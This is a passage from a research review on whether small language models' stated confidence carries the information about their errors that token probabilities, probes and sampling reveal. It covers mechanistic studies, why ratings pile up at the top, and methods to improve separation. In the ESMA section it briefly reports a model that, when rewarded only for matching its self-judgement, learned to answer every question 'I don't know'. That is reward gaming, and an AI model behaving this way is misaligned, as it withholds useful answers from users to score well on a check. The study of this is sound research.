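Whether the model holds information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out therefore depends on the prompt used in the measurement. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than token confidence does after a bare question, but slightly worse after the original prompt. In eight of the 20 combinations, the better measure changed between these two prompts, and the difference under each prompt was too large to put down to chance.

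Most of the change comes from the instruction to give a short guess. Asking for a probability as well did not improve the ranking. A likely reason is that token probabilities measure how likely the exact wording is. After a bare question, a chat model may tend to reply in a full sentence, so a two-word guess gets a low probability whether it is right or wrong. The average token confidence was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. When the instructions fix the style of the answer, more of the remaining variation in probability comes from its content.

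With the prompt that produced the answers, stated confidence trails token confidence by 0.055 (interval 0.046 to 0.065). Kim and Kang argue that no prompt gives a neutral reading, but someone checking a model's own answers will naturally use this one. This difference is the best available estimate of what the ratings leave out in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, at least on short open questions. It is much smaller than the gap between Cacioli's two studies.

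Token confidence can also look better than it is if researchers compute it on the reference answer instead of the model's answer. When Kim and Kang did this, the AUROC rose to 0.783. The calculation needs the answer key, so nobody could use it on a question whose answer they didn't already know.

The prompt mattered less on multiple-choice questions, where the model only had to write a letter. Changing the prompt shifted AUROC by 0.043 on average and never reversed the comparison.

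Researchers also train probes, simple classifiers that predict correctness from a model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass forward as it processes text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter model built for forecasting, a probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and the stated probabilities had one of 0.758, so the two ranked the answers about equally well. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. This may not be typical of small models, since a forecasting model presumably gets more practice at stating probabilities than most. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, in Gemma 3 4B, the spread of the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did.

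### When does the model compute its rating?

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and retrieve the result later. Kumaran and colleagues tested which happens, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then the request for a rating. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so any information about confidence found in the model at the line break must predate the request.

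The researchers took the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence cases. Adding it to the activations at the line break raised the rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. They also copied activations from the line break after a low-confidence answer into a prompt with a high-confidence answer. The rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence case had much less effect. Changes at the line break had their largest effect in earlier layers than changes at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the rating. This is what one would expect if the model stores the information first and retrieves it later.

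In another experiment, they stopped the last token from drawing directly on the question and answer. This altered about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Stopping it from drawing on the line break altered up to 21%. The effect is real but leaves most ratings unchanged, so retrieval from the line break is probably one route among several. (It also appeared only with a very short prompt and a 0–9 scale. The longer prompt had many other tokens through which the information could pass.)

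Qwen2.5 7B, the only small model in the study, showed the same pattern, though adding and subtracting the confidence difference had a weaker effect than in Gemma. Most of the pattern also appeared in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Gemma's stored signal contains information that its token probabilities don't. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. But on trivia questions, stated confidence was no better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

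### Two directions in Qwen2.5 7B

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, make the strongest case that small models hold information about their errors that their stated confidence leaves out. They trained a probe on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. Its predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual success rates. Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

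Each probe gives every activation a weight, and the two sets of weights define two directions. Miao and Ungar found that the cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. They report similar results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and conclude that small models encode their accuracy well but don't use that information when they state a number.

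A right angle between two probes is weak evidence that they pick up different information. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one of them and a probe that reads only the other have weights at right angles but give the same readings. For AUROC, the relevant measure is how closely the readings agree from question to question.

The accuracy probe also reads activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, so it can predict that a question is hard for the model but can't detect that a particular attempt has gone wrong. For the stated confidence in this comparison, the prompt asks the model to rate its chance of solving a problem without solving it, whereas most of the tests of small models ask for a rating of an answer.

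The same limits apply to Miao and Ungar's "reasoning contamination" result. They compared directions for high confidence and high accuracy, and found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only had to rate a problem and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve it. They attribute the drop to reasoning that interferes with confidence. But their prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and the activations come from before the model has written either. The instruction to solve the problem may change how the model represents its confidence, but the reasoning itself can't be the cause. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason first and give a rating at the end.

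### Why do ratings pile up at the top?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for saturation, and more than one of them may be true.

Miao and Ungar favour the explanation that the model has a graded internal signal but converts almost all of it into the same few high numbers. Cacioli interprets the 524-question test in the same way. Results from Llama 3 8B give this explanation some support. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that lowered the model's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, close to its actual accuracy. The training mainly sharpened the link between late activations and the stated number rather than lowering every rating equally, which suggests that the model already had some of the information it needed.

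The format of the rating may be part of the problem. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 80% of uncertain cases when it had to choose a number, but in 14% when it used words. Most of the probability was on the top number even in the uncertain cases, so greedy decoding does not explain the overconfident ratings.

But three small models gave many more ratings below the ceiling with Kim and Kang's prompt than with Cacioli's, so the amount of information lost in the last step can't be fixed for small models.

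Another explanation is that training rewards confident replies. Developers often tune a chat model with a reward model, a second model that scores replies according to human preferences. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, which found that reward models tend to give confident replies higher scores whether or not the replies are correct. A chat model trained on those scores would learn to sound confident.

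Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models, three of them small. Each model gave a percentage confidence for each of the four options in MMLU questions. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which the same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned | Extra confidence when the answer is its own |
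|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.348 | 0.513 | 8 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.454 | 0.654 | 20 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.456 | 0.713 | 12 points |

Instruction tuning made the stated confidence of all three small models worse calibrated, but the base versions were badly calibrated too, so tuning isn't the whole cause. Three-quarters of the options in this test are wrong, so habitually giving high ratings raises the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE doesn't show whether the base versions were any better at telling right options from wrong ones.

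Instruction tuning seems to leave token confidence largely intact, whatever it does to stated confidence. In Cacioli's corrected results, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.847 for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.833 for the instruction-tuned one, a difference too small to rely on given the remaining marking errors. Miao and Ungar found that a confidence direction taken from a base model still works after tuning. Shifting the activations of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B along it moved the average rating from 88 down to 39 or up to 99. The tuned model can therefore produce low ratings, but it rarely does so without such a shift.

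The last column of the table supports a third explanation, that models favour their own answers. The wording of the answer was identical in both conditions, so only its apparent author can account for the difference. Kim and Kang found a related effect without naming an author. Models rated their own wrong answers 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answers to the same questions. They gave almost the same rating to their own right answers as to reference answers that were worded differently, which suggests that the effect depends more on an answer's content than on whether the wording is the model's own.

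A model that favours its own answers can be overconfident without getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. In ordinary use, a model rates only its own answers, so a bias that adds the same number of points to each leaves their order unchanged, except where ratings reach the maximum of 100. With 15 points added, ratings of 75 and 85 become 90 and 100, but ratings of 85 and 95 both become 100. The bias therefore harms separation most in models whose ratings are already high.

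*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of the internals of models this small, is also relevant to whether models favour their own answers. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answered questions and then rated each answer from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced confident wrong answers with the right ones and kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They traced this reduction to a small set of connections, mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections accounted for most of it. Only three of the ten components most important to the reduction were also among the ten most important for retrieving the answer.

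Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacements in Qwen. The figures below are average drops in the gap between the model's scores for high and low ratings.

| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Drop |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 8.5 |
| Another accepted form of the right answer | 8.2 |
| A plausible wrong answer | 7.7 |
| An unrelated phrase of similar length | 8.7 |

Any replacement lowered confidence by about the same amount, so this circuit responds to whether the answer is the one the model gave and hardly at all to whether it is right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's confidence reflects what it said rather than what is true. But they had selected cases in which replacing the model's answer with the right one lowered confidence. The cases they set aside, in which it raised confidence, depended on a different circuit that shared none of the ten most important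 components. A 3-billion-parameter model may therefore have some components that respond to correctness, but the experiment can't show how much they contribute to ratings in general.

The fourth explanation is that a rating reflects how willing the model is to commit to its answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. In a separate, later step, each model decided whether to give its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B.

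Stated confidence predicted whether the model would withhold an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The median difference in AUROC was 0.20 for numeric ratings, compared with 0.02 for token confidence. This could happen just because the model withholds answers below some level of confidence, so Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token confidence could predict. For ratings on a ten-category scale, the remainder still predicted withholding (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

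Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations from just after each answer. The probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Combining token confidence with both kinds of stated confidence predicted correctness about as well. In this model, at least, the probes found no information about errors beyond what the outputs already contained.

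Every model in Kumaran's study has at least 27 billion parameters, so applying the result to small models is extrapolation. The closest evidence from a small model counts slightly against doing so. In Cacioli's tests, Gemma 3 1B withdrew wrong answers more readily than right ones, yet it rated 96% of its exam answers at exactly 100. Its ratings should have varied more if they reflected its readiness to keep an answer. However, the withdrawal and rating tests used different questions, and nobody seems to have collected ratings, token probabilities and keep-or-withdraw decisions from a small model on the same answers.

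## Can a small model's stated confidence be made to separate better?

Users and developers can raise the AUROC of a small model's stated confidence, in some tests by more than 0.1. Recalibration can't do this, because it never changes which of two answers ranks higher. Raising AUROC requires information missing from the original rating. That information can come from the probabilities the model assigns to different digits, ratings of other possible answers, written reasoning or training.

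### Averaging over the digits

When a model writes "90", greedy decoding keeps the most probable digits and discards the alternatives. Merdjanovska and colleagues use those alternatives. They read the probability of every digit *d* in the tens place and in the units place, and calculate an average:

average rating = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit is *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit is *d*)

Suppose a model rates two answers 90. For the first answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.95 and 8 with probability 0.05, and the units digit is 0 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4. The probability-weighted average rating is 89.5 + 2, or 91.5. For the second answer, the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.55, 8 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.20, and the units digit is 0 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Its average is 81.5 + 0.5, or 82. The first answer therefore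 has a higher average, even though the model wrote 90 for both.

The method needs no extra generation, only access to the token probabilities. On film-review sentences, it increased the number of distinct ratings Qwen3-32B produced from 8 to 630. A user who wanted at least 98% accuracy then had to discard 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

Across four classification tasks, the area under the accuracy–rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. AUROC is the better guide to how much information the digits add, because breaking ties at random leaves it unchanged on average. Random tie-breaking would increase the area under a stepped accuracy–rejection curve, because the user could then discard part of a tied group.

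The gain could be larger in small models than in Qwen3-32B because small models' ratings tie more often. In the earlier 500-answer example, 84% of the pairs were tied. If averaging put the right answer ahead in 60% of those pairs and didn't change the order of the other pairs, AUROC would rise from 0.565 to about 0.65. If the digit probabilities were unrelated to correctness, AUROC would stay at 0.565.

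The formula needs some adaptation for small models. It covers only two-digit numbers, so a rating of 100, which Gemma 3 1B gave to almost every exam answer, needs separate treatment. It also assumes that each digit is a separate token. Llama 3 models encode numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, so a user would average over whole numbers instead, which also covers 100.

### Rating the rival answers too

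A model with little information about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan might state 90% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 90% confidence that he was born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use this example to explain what they call suggestibility, a tendency to accept a claim because it appears in the prompt. The two claims can't both be true, so their ratings should add up to at most 100, but they add up to 180. A rating of 90 for 1980 therefore doesn't show that the model would rate that year above others.

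They fix this by dividing each rating by the total for all the candidate answers, then multiplying by 100. The ratings for the question about 1980 total 180, so its 90 becomes 50. If the model also gives 90 to Canberra as the capital of Australia, but only 5 each to Sydney and Melbourne, the total is 100 and Canberra keeps its 90. Two equal ratings can therefore end up far apart, because the total depends on the question.

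The procedure compares the model's answer with rivals found by beam search, which keeps several of the most probable outputs instead of one. The model rates each answer in its own prompt, because a model given all the answers together can make the ratings add up by simple arithmetic. A separate language model with 184 million parameters checks which answers contradict each other, and the calculation gives less weight to rivals that repeat one another or are compatible with the main answer. It normalises the main answer's rating only if the weighted total of the ratings is at least 100. The full method, DINCO, averages the resulting rating with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one.

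Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested four small models on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. These are the AUROCs when the models wrote their ratings as percentages.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples | Normalised rating | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.697 | 0.780 | 0.812 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.773 | 0.808 | 0.825 | 0.857 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.731 | 0.713 | 0.787 | 0.791 |
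| Qwen3 8B | 0.791 | 0.785 | 0.870 | 0.857 |

Normalising raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.12 in every model, but it needs many more model calls per question. With five rivals and five samples, DINCO took about 32% more computation than drawing ten samples alone.

The scores in the first column are surprisingly good. Gemma 3 4B reached 0.731 there, but only 0.554 in Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, which used questions from the same collection. Cacioli asked for the answer and the rating in one reply, whereas Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked for the rating in a new prompt that showed the question and the answer. Differences in marking may explain some of the gap. Still, a second prompt adds only one short output, so it is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

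The check for contradictions is essential. In a run with Qwen3 8B that measured confidence by the probability of "Yes", normalising raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853, but without the check it lowered AUROC to 0.778. The same run shows how suggestible the model can be. Asked what a character in *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case, it answered "A gun" with a confidence of 1.00, but it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and 0.99 to a jar of pickles. Normalising cut its confidence in the gun to 0.17. (The listed answer is a machine gun, so this may have been too harsh.)

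Normalising can also fail on longer texts. When Qwen3 8B rated individual claims from biographies it had written, normalising lowered the AUROC of its written ratings from 0.749 to 0.693. Adding agreement among sampled biographies raised it to 0.779. For Gemma 3 4B, both steps helped, raising AUROC from 0.648 to 0.744 and then to 0.808.

### Reasoning before the rating

The most striking evidence that reasoning helps comes from DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) controlled how long the model reasoned before it gave an answer and a percentage. They cut the reasoning off at a set length and added the word "Wait" to prolong it when it ended early. On 270 questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning. The average confidence stayed near 95 for right answers but fell to about 80 for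 wrong ones.

Accuracy also rose, from 41% to 63%, which could explain some of the improvement. On questions of fact, however, 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 while accuracy hardly changed (51% and 53%). With reasoning, each question used about 220 tokens instead of 15.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no confidence to report until it has explored possible answers in writing. A second model given only the reasoning could produce much the same ratings, which fits their conclusion. But the information might be present in the model even without reasoning, and just not be reflected in the confidence it states.

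There is also reason for some caution about the size of the gain. R1 was trained to reason before answering, so its ratings may be unusually bad when it can't. The factual questions came partly from TriviaQA and partly from SimpleQA, which was designed to be hard for leading models. A model that merely gave lower ratings on SimpleQA questions would get a good AUROC on the mixture.

Reasoning made almost no difference for another model of the same size, Qwen3-32B. Its AUROC on Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tasks was 0.661 without reasoning and 0.659 with it. This may be because tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive require little reasoning.

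Small models that reason first still rarely state low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per maths question from Qwen3 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E2B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B, and fewer than 5% of the confidence ratings were below 50. Before any further training, Qwen3 8B had an average AUROC of 0.72 on maths and 0.66 on other tasks. These scores are respectable for a small model, but they don't show how much the reasoning contributed, because Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with scores when reasoning was switched off.

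### Training on yes-or-no self-judgements

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to report whether they know an answer. The model gets each trivia question in two separate conversations, answering it in one and reporting whether it knows the answer in the other.

Their method, ESMA, makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the copies that scored best. A copy earns one point for a right answer and another for a self-judgement that matches the result. The point for right answers is necessary because, when the researchers first rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer every question with "I don't know" and then correctly judge that it didn't know the answer.

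After training, AUROC was about 0.75 for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes. The confidence used here is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", not a confidence the models stated. The models also wrote "Yes" or "No", and the AUROC of those written answers can be calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers in each group.

| AUROC on TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
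|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes", before training | 0.672 | 0.601 | 0.676 |
| Probability of "Yes", after calibration training | 0.699 | 0.640 | 0.709 |
| Probability of "Yes", after ESMA | 0.751 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| Written "Yes" or "No", before training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Written "Yes" or "No", after ESMA | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The written answers also improved, but they separate right from wrong less well than the probabilities do, partly because two categories produce many ties. None of these figures is for a 0–100 rating.

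The second row shows that training can greatly improve calibration with little improvement in separation. Calibration training cut the 3B model's ECE from 0.733 to a near-perfect 0.021 but raised its AUROC by only 0.04. ESMA raised AUROC by 0.15.

The gains carry over to other questions, though they shrink as the questions become less like trivia. Park and colleagues measured this by computing d′ from how often the model says "Yes" when it is right and when it is wrong. Without further training, the 1.5B model's d′ rose from 0.30 to 1.12 on another trivia set, but only from 0.08 to 0.22 on ARC-Challenge. The 7B model's d′ rose more on ARC-Challenge, from 0.19 to 0.53.

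A model could get some of this benefit by noticing which names and topics are familiar. To test this, the researchers taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then applied ESMA using ordinary trivia. The model's d′ on questions about those events rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Familiarity from earlier training can't explain the increase, since the events don't exist.

ESMA took just under four hours to train the 1.5B model on two A100 data-centre graphics cards, and reached a d′ of 0.93 on the original trivia questions. A standard reinforcement learning method took more than 16 hours and reached 0.70. The ESMA-trained model judges itself without seeing its answer, though, so it can't detect a mistake in a particular reply.

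### Training the written rating

To train a model to give better ratings, the training data must include examples of low confidence as well as high. Cacioli found this when an experiment with Gemma 3 4B failed. He had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and turned the number of right answers to each question into a target rating from 5 to 95. His registered plan kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. Almost all the remaining targets were 95, and after training on them the model's AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

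Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, reached only 0.501, so the model had learned something about which answers were right. The trained model rated nearly every answer either 95 or 5. Answers rated 95 were right 77.1% of the time, and those rated 5 were right 22.3% of the time. The training also lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. This second experiment was not in the registered plan, and nobody has yet repeated it.

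He compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for ten samples, and says that training recovers about three-quarters of what the samples contain. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many of the ten samples were right, which requires the answer key. Agreement among ten samples, which a user could measure, gave the same model an AUROC of 0.713 in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test. The trained rating may therefore be as good as sampling, with a tenth of the computation per question.

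The evidence that this training transfers to new tasks is weak. On MMLU exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but reported accuracy also rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. That would make a 4B model trained on 2,000 trivia questions almost as accurate as Gemma 3 27B in Cacioli's atlas. The trained model wrote its answers in a new format, and Cacioli used a different parser for it. A parsing or marking problem seems more likely than such a large gain in knowledge, and it would also affect the AUROC.

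Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, argue that models are overconfident largely because their ratings don't depend on the answers they have given, and fine-tune models to correct this. Kim and Kang's small models had the same weakness, since they rated plausible wrong answers almost as highly as reference answers. Making ratings depend on the answer could change how answers rank by confidence, and it might help most on multiple-choice questions, where all the options look plausible.

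In the broadest test of training on a small model, Wang and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to compare five reinforcement learning methods that reward both right answers and accurate ratings. One of them, RLCR, gives a point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the rating and the result. Because the model learns only from ratings it writes, how often it writes a rating limits how strongly training can push it towards or away from that rating. Wang and colleagues prove this limit, which means that ratings the model almost never writes get almost no training.

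To fix this, they fine-tune the model before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each maths question and set each response's target confidence to the average of two numbers: the percentage of the 50 that were right, and the response's own score, which is 100 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 60% were right, a right response gets a target of 80 and a wrong one a target of 30. They then use equal numbers of examples for each target, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right responses.

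All the training used maths questions. The other tasks in the table include trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.799 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| Reinforcement learning only, five methods | 0.684–0.824 | 0.622–0.699 | 0.240–0.480 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 0.797–0.870 | 0.630–0.739 | 0.173–0.189 |

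On the new tasks, fine-tuning alone nearly halved the calibration error (ECE), but it made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When reinforcement learning was added, AUROC on those tasks was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than the untrained model's for four of the five methods and slightly lower for the fifth. On maths, it was 0.08 to 0.15 higher for all five.

After training, accuracy was higher on maths and about the same on the other tasks. A developer needs powerful hardware to get these gains in separation, since Wang and colleagues used a machine with eight data-centre graphics cards.

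*CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to rate their confidence both before and after reasoning. Its 7B model matched or beat the AUROC of the strongest single-rating method on two of four question sets. No rival method beat it on both AUROC and ECE, and some improved one measure but made the other worse.
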